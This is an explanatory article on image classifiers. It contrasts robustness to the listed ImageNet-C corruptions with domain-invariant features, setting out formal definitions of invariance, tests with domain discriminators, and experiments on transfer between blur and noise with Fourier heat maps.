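# Domain-invariant features and corruption robustness in image classifiers

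## What is the difference between domain-invariant features and robustness to listed corruptions?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "tortoise" or "school bus" to a picture. Developers train it on labelled pictures and usually test it on other pictures from the same collection. A high score on that test is a poor guide to its accuracy on pictures from elsewhere, because fog, a cheap camera, or a switch from photographs to drawings can make the network fail. One remedy is to list distortions and make the classifier accurate under each of them. A more ambitious remedy is to have the network compute features, meaning internal measurements of the image, that work equally well wherever the picture comes from, including sources nobody thought to list.

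### Images, representations and domains

A network receives an image as a grid of colour values. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. The last layer computes one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. The vector that enters this last layer is the image's representation, and its entries are the features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, write a network as f(g(x)), where g computes a representation of the image x and f turns that representation into a label. They use the lowest layers as g, but the network can be split after any layer. Because f receives only g(x), a network trained on photographs may have trouble with sketches. If sketches and photographs of the same animal give very different vectors g(x), f has to classify the sketches with weights fitted to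 photographs.

Training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with the object. Wang and colleagues give the example of tortoises and sea turtles. People mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background alone is good evidence of the class, except when someone photographs a tortoise in water.

A source of images is called a "domain". *Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), defines a domain as a joint distribution of images and labels, meaning how often each kind of image appears with each label. Photographs, pencil sketches and one hospital's scans are three domains. A distribution shift occurs when the test images come from a different distribution than the training images, though the difference may look small to a person. The survey cites an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier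 for people, trained on the photograph collection Caltech101, scored 99.6% on that collection and 11.8% on another, LabelMe.

A corruption is a much narrower kind of change. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, describe corruptions as low-level distortions that affect colours, textures or geometry without changing the picture's meaning. In augmentation, the developer applies similar operations to copies of the training images, keeps their labels, and trains on the result. Mintun and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the test corruptions in advance can therefore adapt to them trivially by adding them to the training set.

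Each corruption technically creates its own domain, since foggy photographs have a different distribution from clean ones. But the shift is unusually limited, because every foggy image has a matching clean image with the same object, pose and framing, and the class proportions stay the same. A sketch of a tortoise usually has no matching photograph, because the artist chose the viewpoint, left out the background and exaggerated the shell.

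### How ImageNet-C measures robustness to a list

The standard list comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and wrote software that applies 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
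- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, from barely visible to nearly destructive, and the software adds random variation where it can, so that every image gets its own fog pattern. Applying the 15 corruptions at all five severities to 50,000 validation images produces ImageNet-C, which has 3.75 million test images (*Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich applied the same method to CIFAR-10, whose 10,000 test images are colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and called that set CIFAR-10-C.

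A plain average of the error rates would mix easy corruptions with hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's error on each corruption by the error of a baseline model on the same corruption, and average the ratios. If E(s, c) is the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s, then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{\text{model}}(s,c)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{\text{baseline}}(s,c)},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

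CE stands for corruption error and mCE for mean corruption error. Lower is better, and authors usually multiply both by 100. For example, on a list of only two corruptions, brightness and noise, a baseline might misclassify 40% of the brightened images and 80% of the noisy ones, averaged over severities, while a new model misclassifies 20% and 60%. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.75, which average to an mCE of 62.5%. The new model gained 20 percentage points on both corruptions, but the gain on brightness lowered the mCE more because the baseline had fewer errors there. This effect is large in the real benchmark, where the baseline is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that misclassifies 56.5% of the images under brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise. Reducing the error by ten points therefore lowers the CE by about 18 points for brightness and about 11 for impulse noise.

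An mCE is therefore different from an error rate. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classifies 39.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly, an error rate of 60.8%, and has an mCE of 76.7.

A reader also needs to know the baseline to compare two mCE values, because it sets both the scale of the score and the weight of each corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, which is fair within one paper. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses its own normally trained network as the baseline on CIFAR-10-C, so that network scores 100 by construction. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) uses AlexNet as the baseline on ImageNet-C and Yin and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10-C. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and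 colleagues, 2019) also uses AlexNet on ImageNet-C, but averages the raw errors on CIFAR-10-C without a baseline. The list of corruptions also varies a little between papers. The 15 that Yin and colleagues report on for CIFAR-10-C include speckle noise and Gaussian blur but not Gaussian noise or frost.

### The goal that Yin and colleagues stated

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant their list of 15 corruptions as a sample. They wanted to know how classifiers perform on novel corruptions, and they expected a better score to indicate general robustness because the 15 are diverse. To keep the listed corruptions novel to the classifiers, they discouraged training on them and supplied four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) on which researchers could tune their methods.

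These rules prevent direct training on the listed corruptions, but a method can still be fitted to the list indirectly. A researcher who tries twenty augmentation recipes and publishes the one with the best ImageNet-C score has fitted the recipe to the list, even though no network trained on it. In the conclusion of their 2019 paper, Yin and colleagues warned that researchers who use augmentation must take care not to overfit to the held-out corruptions. Their experiments had shown that training on noise improved accuracy under noise but reduced it under fog and contrast corruptions. They described the goal as learning "domain invariant features", rather than merely becoming "robust to a specific set of corruptions". They also expected that benchmarks would have to change as methods improved, and doubted that augmentation alone would solve the problem.

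Their conclusion uses the phrase "domain invariant features" twice without defining it. Robustness to listed corruptions is accuracy measured on a finite set of distortions. For ImageNet-C, it is determined by 75 error rates, and two laboratories that test the same model on the same files will get the same result. A representation is domain-invariant if a specified relation between images, features and labels holds in every domain of an open-ended set (which relation depends on the formal definition). No finite test can establish this, but a single new domain where the relation fails can refute it.

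A single network can also have one property without the other. Suppose fog shifts the representation of every image by the same amount, in a direction to which the final layer gives no weight. The class scores stay the same, so the network is as accurate in fog as in clear weather, even though its representation changes. Conversely, a network that computes the same vector for every image has a perfectly invariant representation but cannot distinguish the classes. Invariant features are therefore useful for classification only if they still carry the information that separates the classes.

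Mintun and colleagues set a standard between domain invariance and robustness to listed corruptions. In their view, an ideal model withstands any valid corruption, including those that have never appeared in a benchmark. They caution that gains on a fixed, finite list may not carry over to dissimilar corruptions. Like domain invariance, their standard is open-ended, but it covers only low-level distortions, so a model could meet it fully and still fail on drawings.

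"Any domain" has to exclude some domains. Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical result of Ben-David and colleagues that nobody can guarantee good performance on new data without some restriction on how the new data relate to the training data. For example, if a second domain had the same photographs but with the labels "tortoise" and "sea turtle" swapped, a classifier that labeled these animals correctly in one domain would mislabel them in the other. The goal therefore makes sense only for domains where the depicted object determines the label as it did in training, such as sketches. People show how much is possible within that limit. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that humans cope easily with new photo filters and even with abstract changes of structure and style.

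### A classifier for fog and blur, tested on sketches

A much-studied network from 2020 illustrates the difference. It is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with two augmentation methods, AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of an image, and DeepAugment, which alters the image as it passes through another neural network. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports corruption errors for this network and for a plain ResNet-50. Multiplying these by AlexNet's errors gives approximate error rates for fog and defocus blur.

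ImageNet-Sketch is a separate test set of about 50,000 sketch-like images that Wang and colleagues collected in the same 1,000 classes. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy of both networks on it.

| Test images | Error, plain ResNet-50 | Error, with both augmentations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 23.9% | 24.2% | *The Many Faces of Robustness* |
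| Fog | about 54% | about 44% | calculated from *The Many Faces of Robustness* |
| Defocus blur | about 62% | about 41% | calculated from *The Many Faces of Robustness* |
| All 15 corruptions | 60.8% | 41.9% | *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* |
| Sketches | 75.9% | 67.4% | Mao and colleagues |

Augmentation removed nearly a third of the errors on the listed corruptions and about a ninth of the errors on sketches. The gain on sketches is evidence that augmentation teaches a network more than how to handle distortions like those in training. But the augmented network still misclassifies two in three sketches, compared with one in four ordinary photographs. On a different set of artistic renditions, which includes cartoons and video-game graphics, *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that augmentation reduced error from 63.9% to 53.2%. With or without augmentation,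 the network misclassifies only about 8% of ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

The representation may not account for all of the accuracy gap on sketches. A drawing without colour may lack the information that distinguishes two species of bird, in which case no features could recover the label. Accuracy also does not show whether the failure lies in g, which may compute different features for sketches, or in f, which may misuse sound features. The gap does show that a good mCE cannot replace a test on a new domain.

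Later, *ImageNet-D* (2024) compared four augmentation methods, including AugMix and DeepAugment, with a baseline network. Augmentation again improved *ImageNet-C* scores, but the four methods did about as well as the baseline or worse on new test images made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The baseline classified only 10.22% of these new images correctly.

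## What must stay the same across domains for a representation to count as invariant?

Yin and colleagues called for domain-invariant features without saying what must stay the same across domains. Researchers use at least four definitions of invariance, and a representation can satisfy one while failing another. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) sort training methods by the definition each is based on and find that the definitions often contradict each other.

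In the formulas below, X is an image, Y is its label, and Z = g(X) is its representation. P_d denotes probability in domain d, and a vertical bar means "given".

### Four definitions

Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in every domain, whatever the labels:

$$P_d(Z)=P_{d'}(Z)\quad\text{for all domains } d,d'.$$

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) trains a network to produce features that do not indicate which domain an image came from. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (Nguyen, Gal and colleagues, 2021) shows that marginal invariance holds exactly when the mutual information between the representation Z and the domain is zero, meaning that Z carries no information about the domain.

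Class-conditional invariance makes the same demand within each class:

$$P_d(Z\mid Y=y)=P_{d'}(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every class } y.$$

One definition requires the vectors for each class to have the same distribution in every domain, though the number of images per class may differ. For example, sketches of dogs must produce the same distribution of vectors as photographs of dogs. Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, adopt this definition, as do Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*.

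Predictor invariance reverses the conditioning:

$$P_d(Y\mid Z=z)=P_{d'}(Y\mid Z=z).$$

If 90% of the photographs with a given vector show dogs, then 90% of the sketches with that vector must too. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, trace a long line of work on this condition to invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for a subset of the measured variables with a stable relation to the label. *DivIL* (2025) restricts the equality to vectors that occur in both domains, which matters for neural networks.

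Some authors require less. Invariant risk minimization, a well-known training method, requires only that one final classifier be the best possible in every domain. According to *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), when there are two classes, this means only that the set of vectors where the probability of a class crosses one half must be the same across domains, whereas predictor invariance requires every probability to be the same. *Respecting Domain Relations* (Wang, Loog and van Gemert, 2020) likewise requires only that the most probable label for each vector be the same across domains.

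Transformation invariance compares individual images instead of distributions. For a transformation t, such as adding fog, it requires

$$g(t(x))=g(x)\quad\text{for every image } x.$$

Wang and Veitch list this as the aim of data augmentation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires the predicted label, rather than the representation, to stay the same. For example, a classifier of cell images should give the same answer whichever hospital took the picture. This requirement is weaker because the representation can change without the final layer producing a different label.

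Papers use similar names for different kinds of invariance. Nguyen and colleagues use "conditional distribution alignment" for predictor invariance, while Li and colleagues use "conditional invariant" for class-conditional invariance. The only reliable way to tell which kind a paper means is to check its formula.

### Colour and shape: a worked example

Suppose a classifier has to separate dogs from cats, and its representation is a single feature that takes the value "dog" or "cat".

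The first example feature is colour, with brown counting as "dog" and grey as "cat". Half the animals in each domain are dogs. The colour matches the class in 95% of photographs but only 50% of sketches, because the people who drew the sketches used whatever crayon was at hand.

Now suppose the feature is shape, which matches the class 90% of the time for both dogs and cats, in photographs and sketches alike. Half the photographs show dogs, but 80% of the sketches in this second collection do. The share of sketches with a dog-like shape is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and 0.72 / 0.74, or about 97%, of those sketches show dogs.

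| | Colour, photographs | Colour, sketches | Shape, photographs | Shape, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dogs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| P(feature = dog) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| P(feature = dog, given a dog) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(dog, given feature = dog) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Colour satisfies marginal invariance but not class-conditional or predictor invariance. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on it falls from 95% on photographs to 50%, which is chance, on sketches. Nguyen and colleagues construct an extreme case of the same failure, where the representation has the same distribution in two domains but its labels differ so much between them that accuracy in the new domain is 0%.

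Shape satisfies class-conditional invariance but fails the marginal and predictor versions, yet a classifier that relies on it is 90% accurate in both domains. Although the class probabilities for a given shape change between domains, the most likely class stays the same. A dog-like shape still most likely means a dog, and a cat-like shape still means a cat with probability 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Shape therefore meets the weaker standard of Wang, Loog and van Gemert. It would fail that standard if dogs made up more than 90% of the sketches, because a cat-like shape would then belong to a dog more often than to a cat.

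Bayes' rule explains the pattern:

$$P_d(Y\mid Z)=\frac{P_d(Z\mid Y)\,P_d(Y)}{P_d(Z)}.$$

If a representation is class-conditionally invariant and the class proportions P_d(Y) are the same in every domain, then P_d(Z) and P_d(Y | Z) are the same too. Shui and colleagues prove a version of this for balanced classes that also covers approximate invariance. When the proportions differ, class-conditional invariance no longer guarantees marginal or predictor invariance. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a representation can be both marginally and predictor-invariant only if the class proportions are equal across domains, because P_d(Z) and P_d(Y | Z) together determine P_d(Y).

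Marginal invariance can reduce accuracy when class proportions differ between domains. Suppose half the photographs and 80% of the sketches show dogs, and a classifier labels every photograph correctly. If its representation has the same distribution in both domains, it also outputs "dog" for half the sketches, so it mislabels at least 30% of them. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) uses a similar example with cats and dogs to argue against matching marginal distributions when class proportions shift.

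Predictor invariance can also hold on its own. Suppose that in both photographs and sketches, 90% of animals with a dog-like shape and 10% of those with a cat-like shape are dogs, but dog-like shapes make up half of the photographs and 80% of the sketches. Predictor invariance holds because the probability that an animal is a dog, given its shape, is the same in both domains. However, the share of dogs that have a dog-like shape rises from 90% in photographs to 97% in sketches.

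Goddard and Xiang consider full predictor invariance too strict when the relation between features and labels can itself change. They split the probability of a label into a fixed function, which can be learned from the training domains, and a quantity that varies by domain but can be estimated without labels. For example, if the shape feature is known to be right 90% of the time and 74% of unlabelled sketches have dog-like shapes, solving 0.74 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) gives the share of dogs, p, as 0.8. Bayes' rule then gives a corrected probability of 0.97 that a sketch with a dog-like shape shows a dog. This method requires unlabelled images from the new domain, which developers don't have for a domain that nobody foresaw.

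### How the causes of the data decide which definition fits

Wang and Veitch argue that the right definition of invariance depends on what causes what. Their example is a real network that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance differed between clinics, possibly because of factors such as room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of the eye drops that widen the pupil. These nuisance factors alter the photograph but do not cause the disease, though they can still be correlated with it. For instance, if staff leave the light on more often for patients who see badly, a network may learn to use the lighting as evidence of the disease.

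The ideal representation of a patient's image would be the same if only the lighting had been different. Wang and Veitch call this counterfactual invariance. Nobody can check it directly without knowing the nuisance factors, so Wang and Veitch derive which observable invariance it implies.

In the retina case, the disease produces the signs in the image, so the representation must satisfy class-conditional invariance. Predictor invariance follows when the stable features cause the label, as when a doctor predicts a disease from tests that include its risk factors. Marginal invariance follows in cases such as predicting whether readers will rate a product review as helpful, where a hidden influence on the ratings varies by product type but does not affect the stable part of the text. Enforcing the wrong condition can make a network depend more on the nuisance factors.

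Image classification usually resembles the retina case. Li and colleagues make the same point with face recognition, where a person's identity determines the picture and each camera angle is a domain. This favours class-conditional invariance for a task such as recognizing dogs in sketches, though the direction of causation can be debated. An annotator labels a photograph found on the web by looking at it, so the label is an effect of the image. Wang and Veitch also leave open how often real shifts have the structure their theorems assume.

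### Invariant over the observed domains, or over all possible ones

The formulas all include the condition "for all domains" but don't specify which domains. In practice, a developer can check only the available domains. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, therefore distinguish two properties. They call a representation domain-invariant if predictor invariance holds over the observed domains, and domain-general, with respect to a given causal graph, if it holds over every domain the graph can generate. A causal graph is a diagram of which variables influence which others. It fixes some mechanisms and lets other parts of the process vary, and each variation produces a domain.

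This definition turns Yin and colleagues' goal into a claim that can be true or false, because "any domain" now means any domain that the graph allows. A domain with swapped labels is excluded because the swap breaks a mechanism that the graph holds fixed. However, the definition is only as good as the graph, which is an assumption about the world that the training images cannot fully confirm.

Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that a representation which captures only some of the causes of a label can be invariant across the training domains but not in a new one. For example, suppose a disease occurs in exactly those people who have both a certain gene variant and a certain chemical exposure, and that the two occur independently. In each of two training hospitals, 90% of patients have had the exposure. The probability of disease given the variant is therefore 0.9 in both, so the variant alone looks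 like an invariant feature. In a third hospital, where only 20% have had the exposure, that probability is 0.2. The mechanism of the disease is the same in all three hospitals, but the variant looked invariant because the exposure rate did not differ between the two training hospitals.

Shui and colleagues give a different kind of counterexample. They take two domains whose images are points in two separate intervals on a line, and define a representation that cuts the second interval in half and lays the pieces over the first so that the classes match. Over the two observed domains, the representation is both class-conditionally invariant and predictor-invariant, and the classifier makes no errors. But the representation matches the domains by an arbitrary rule fitted to their exact positions, so when the second domain shifts slightly along the line, points cross the cut and the classifier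 mislabels them. Shui and colleagues conclude that a representation must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the image cause only small changes in the vector.

Adding more training domains helps to expose such rules, but it can also rule out useful features. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that, if class-conditional invariance must hold exactly, the best representation for a larger set of domains never contains more information about the label than the best one for a subset. This is because any representation that qualifies for the larger set also qualifies for the subset. For example, colour helps to recognize birds in photographs, but the representation must discard it once the set includes pencil drawings. A representation that is invariant over a very wide set of domains may therefore be less accurate on ordinary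 photographs than one that is invariant over a narrower set.

### What invariance to a list of corruptions implies

A corruption benchmark creates its domains by transforming existing images. Piratla and Shankar (2020), in *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation*, use "domain" and "augmentation" interchangeably, and Wang, Loog and van Gemert treat each of seven corruption types in a small version of ImageNet-C as a domain.

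Start with a domain d, pass every image through a transformation t, keep the labels, and call the result d′. Suppose that g(t(x)) = g(x) for every image x in d. Each transformed image then has the same representation and the same label as its original, so the two domains agree on how often each vector occurs with each label:

$$P_{d'}(Z,Y)=P_d(Z,Y).$$

This joint distribution determines the marginal, class-conditional and predictor distributions, so all three are the same in d and d′. If the transformation has a random element, as fog does in ImageNet-C, the argument still holds if g's output is unchanged by every possible fog pattern. A network transformation-invariant to all 15 corruptions at all five severities would therefore satisfy every definition over 76 domains (the clean images and 75 corrupted copies).

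Nguyen and colleagues extend the result to domains without matching pairs of images. They assume that both domains have the same class proportions and that an invertible, differentiable function converts each class's distribution of images in one domain into its distribution in the other. A representation that stays the same when this function is applied to an image is both marginally and predictor-invariant. In principle, the result covers photographs and sketches, but applying it requires finding such a function.

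Matching distributions across domains do not guarantee that each image keeps the same representation. A network could give a foggy beagle the vector of a clear poodle, and a foggy poodle the vector of a clear beagle. If the two breeds are equally common and both carry the label "dog", the distributions of representations stay the same even though fog changes the representation of each image. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, make the same distinction between invariance of each sample and invariance of a distribution.

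Invariance to the list also implies nothing about domains outside it. If a network is invariant to all 75 corruptions, any change to g that affects only pencil sketches leaves every equation about the list true, because none of them involves a sketch. Real training does not alter networks so arbitrarily, and what a network learns from fog may well carry over to sketches, but this has to be tested by experiment.

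Wang and Veitch prove that if a set of transformations t keeps the labels valid and together produces every possible state of the nuisance factors, then enforcing g(t(x)) = g(x) yields the best counterfactually invariant predictor, whatever the causal graph. They call this the gold standard but say it is generally impossible because nobody knows all the nuisance factors. Even a single transformation can make a label invalid; for example, changing a bird's colour may turn it into another species.

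Transformation invariance and accuracy on the list are also separate properties. A constant representation is invariant to every transformation but useless for classification. A network can also be perfectly accurate on clean and foggy images without transformation, marginal or class-conditional invariance. Suppose its representation has one block of features for clean images and another for foggy ones, with the unused block set to zero, and the final layer reads both. Whether the image was foggy can then be determined from the representation, so all three kinds of invariance fail. Predictor invariance holds only vacuously, because under the proviso in *DivIL* there are no shared vectors on which to compare the two domains. An image with an unfamiliar distortion might activate neither block properly.

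### Measuring invariance with a domain discriminator

Researchers compare the distributions of representations from two domains by training a second classifier, called a domain discriminator, to predict an image's domain from its representation. For example, they compute representations for equal numbers of photographs and sketches, train the discriminator on some of them and measure its error on the rest. An error of 50% is chance level.

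The quantity behind this test is a domain divergence that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use to bound a classifier's error in a new domain. Let H be a set of permitted discriminators, each of which outputs 0 or 1. Applied to representations, the divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal H}(P_d,P_{d'})=2\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\bigl|P_d(h(Z)=1)-P_{d'}(h(Z)=1)\bigr|,$$

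where "sup" means the largest value that any discriminator in H can reach. A discriminator that should output 0 on d and 1 on d′ has an average error ε of half of P_d(h(Z) = 1) + P_{d′}(h(Z) = 0). Rearranging gives P_{d′}(h(Z) = 1) − P_d(h(Z) = 1) = 1 − 2ε. This leads to the estimate that Ganin and colleagues use, known as the proxy A-distance:

$$\hat d=2(1-2\varepsilon).$$

It is 0 when the discriminator guesses at chance and 2 when it is always right.

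Applied to the example of dogs and cats, the best possible discriminator gives these results:

| Feature | Accuracy, all images | Divergence | Accuracy, dogs only | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50% | 0 | 72.5% | 0.90 |
| Shape | 62% | 0.48 | 50% | 0 |

Running the discriminator on all images together wrongly ranks colour as more invariant than shape. Colour gets a perfect score although it is useless on sketches, and shape gets a poor score only because the sketches contain more dogs. Running the discriminator on one class at a time tests class-conditional invariance and ranks shape above colour. An experimenter can get the same result by balancing the classes in both domains and comparing class by class. This is easy for listed corruptions because every corrupted image keeps its label.

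If a discriminator can tell which domain unseen images come from with accuracy clearly above chance, that is solid evidence that the distributions differ. Chance-level accuracy is weaker evidence that they agree, since a better discriminator might succeed. Ben-David and colleagues note that their divergence is never larger than the variation divergence, which allows every possible way of separating the domains. For example, if a feature is always 0 in sketches and equally often −1 or +1 in photographs, the best discriminator with a single threshold is right 75% of the time, while one with two thresholds is always right. In representations with hundreds of features, such differences can leave a linear discriminator near chance while a small neural network separates the domains easily. Ganin and colleagues use both linear and neural network discriminators.

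The number of images matters as well. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true divergence exceeds the best value found on m images per domain by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where v, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the discriminators are. For linear discriminators it is the number of features plus one. With ten features and 20,000 images per domain, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.31. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 it is about 4.2, more than the largest possible divergence of 2, so the guarantee is empty. The formula covers the worst case and actual errors are usually much smaller, but a chance-level result on a large network rests on experience with such discriminators rather than on this theorem.

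The result also depends on the layer. If one layer has the same distribution in both domains, every later layer does too, because the later layers compute their output from it. But earlier layers may still separate the domains perfectly when the last layer is invariant, as Piratla and Shankar found in some networks trained with AugMix. A discriminator also compares only the domains it receives, so chance-level accuracy on clean and foggy photographs does not show whether the representation is invariant for sketches. A representation that is constant for all images would also produce chance-level accuracy, so the test needs to be read together with the classifier's accuracy.

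## Does training on some corruptions protect against others?

Researchers usually test whether protection carries over by training a network on one distortion and measuring its accuracy on another. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2021 and used networks that are now old. The results vary widely with how similar the two distortions are, how strong they are, and how many undistorted images the network also trains on.

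### Transfer between kinds of blur

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) tested whether training on one kind of blur helps a network recognise images with another. Defocus blur averages each pixel with its neighbours inside a disk, linear motion blur averages along a straight line, and camera shake averages along a random path. They started from VGG-16, a standard network at the time, trained on mostly sharp ImageNet photographs, and trained it for three more passes over the data with blurred images added. The scores below are top-5 accuracies, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

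| Test images | No extra training | Sharp and defocus (radius 2 to 8) | Sharp and camera shake | Defocus of radius 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 16.1% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 28.0% |

Training on defocus improved accuracy under camera shake, and training on camera shake improved accuracy under defocus. But training on defocus slightly reduced accuracy under horizontal motion blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute this to defocus weakening fine detail in every direction, while horizontal motion weakens it in only one. The last column shows that a network trained on a single blur, with no sharp images, misclassified most sharp photographs, although they contain more information than the blurred ones.

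Vasiljevic and colleagues also compared which features were active for the sharp and blurred versions of an example image. In the original network, the two patterns differed at every layer examined. After training on a mix of sharp and defocused images, the patterns still differed in the early layers but were similar in the last ones. The last layers were therefore approximately invariant to this blur, though the training set had included it.

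### Networks trained on one distortion, compared with people

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran a broader test that compared people with three standard networks. In a laboratory, observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds and assigned it to one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or truck. Over 82,880 trials and twelve kinds of distortion, the observers were about as accurate as the networks on minor colour changes and more accurate on everything else, with the largest advantage on strong distortions such as noise, blur and rotation. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people never encounter many of these exact distortions in daily life, so they must be generalizing from other experience.

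When a separate ResNet-50 was trained from scratch on each of several distortions, each network was far more accurate than the human observers on its own distortion. The architecture can therefore cope with badly degraded images if trained on them. But on other distortions, the specialized networks were only occasionally a little better than a network trained on ordinary colour images, and sometimes worse.

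The most striking failure to generalize involved two kinds of noise that both look like grain to a person. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. A network trained on either one was close to chance accuracy on the other (chance is 6.25% with 16 categories).

Adding more distortions to the training set did not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on uniform noise plus one other distortion, and these did better on a few distortions they had not trained on. But they had also trained for twice as long, and a network trained that long on uniform noise alone improved too. Two other networks each trained on every distortion except one of the two types of noise. They were highly accurate on the distortions they had trained on, but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, compared with over 70%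 for a network that had trained on it.

The strength of the noise may explain much of this result. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) note that they used far weaker noise than Geirhos and colleagues did. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further with Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel a random amount drawn from a bell curve. They left half of the images in each batch clean and tuned the strength of the noise. With well-chosen noise, the network outperformed almost all earlier methods on ImageNet-C, and they report that a later, more elaborate version also improved on corruptions other than noise. Training on a single distortion can therefore protect against more corruptions than the 2018 experiment suggests.

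In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) train separate networks for missing pixels, noise and blur. Each network learns to compute from a distorted image the representation that a frozen copy of the original network computes from the clean one. With strong Gaussian noise in both training and testing, the network trained this way classified 84.6% of images from 100 ImageNet classes correctly, compared with 82.6% for a network trained on noisy images in the ordinary way. They test each network only on its own distortion, including stronger versions of it, so their results do not show whether protection transfers from one kind to another. They leave unknown and mixed corruptions to future work.

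### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues asked why training on noise makes classifiers more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others. Their explanation uses the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and represent broad areas of light and dark. High-frequency waves alternate over a few pixels and represent fine texture and sharp edges.

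To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time to the test images. If X is an image and U_{i,j} is the wave at position (i, j) in the frequency grid, scaled to length 1, the altered image is

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where v sets the strength of the wave and r is +1 or −1 at random. They do this separately for each colour channel, measure the network's error on the altered images, and colour the point (i, j) by that error. Repeating the procedure for every frequency gives a Fourier heat map. On CIFAR-10 they use v = 4. Spread over 32 × 32 pixels, this changes each colour value by roughly an eighth of its full range.

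An ordinarily trained network made many errors at every frequency except the lowest ones. On ImageNet, some single waves of a larger strength reduced accuracy to below 10%, even though a person could still recognize the objects. None of these waves is among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

Networks are sensitive to high frequencies because fine detail helps to predict the label. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with most of the low frequencies removed. People could barely see what remained, but the networks still classified more than half of the images correctly. Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using such detail, which helps as long as the test images contain it too.

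### Why noise training shifts a network towards low frequencies

Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency, whereas most of the energy in a natural image is at low frequencies. Adding noise therefore hides much of the fine detail but leaves the broad pattern visible, so a network trained on noisy images makes fewer errors if it relies on the broad pattern. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the heat map of a network trained this way showed much less sensitivity to high-frequency waves and slightly more to the lowest ones.

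Noise training should therefore help against noise and many blurs, because noise mostly adds high-frequency energy relative to a natural image and many blurs change or remove fine detail. It should hurt performance on fog and low contrast, which mostly alter the low frequencies that the network relies on more after noise training.

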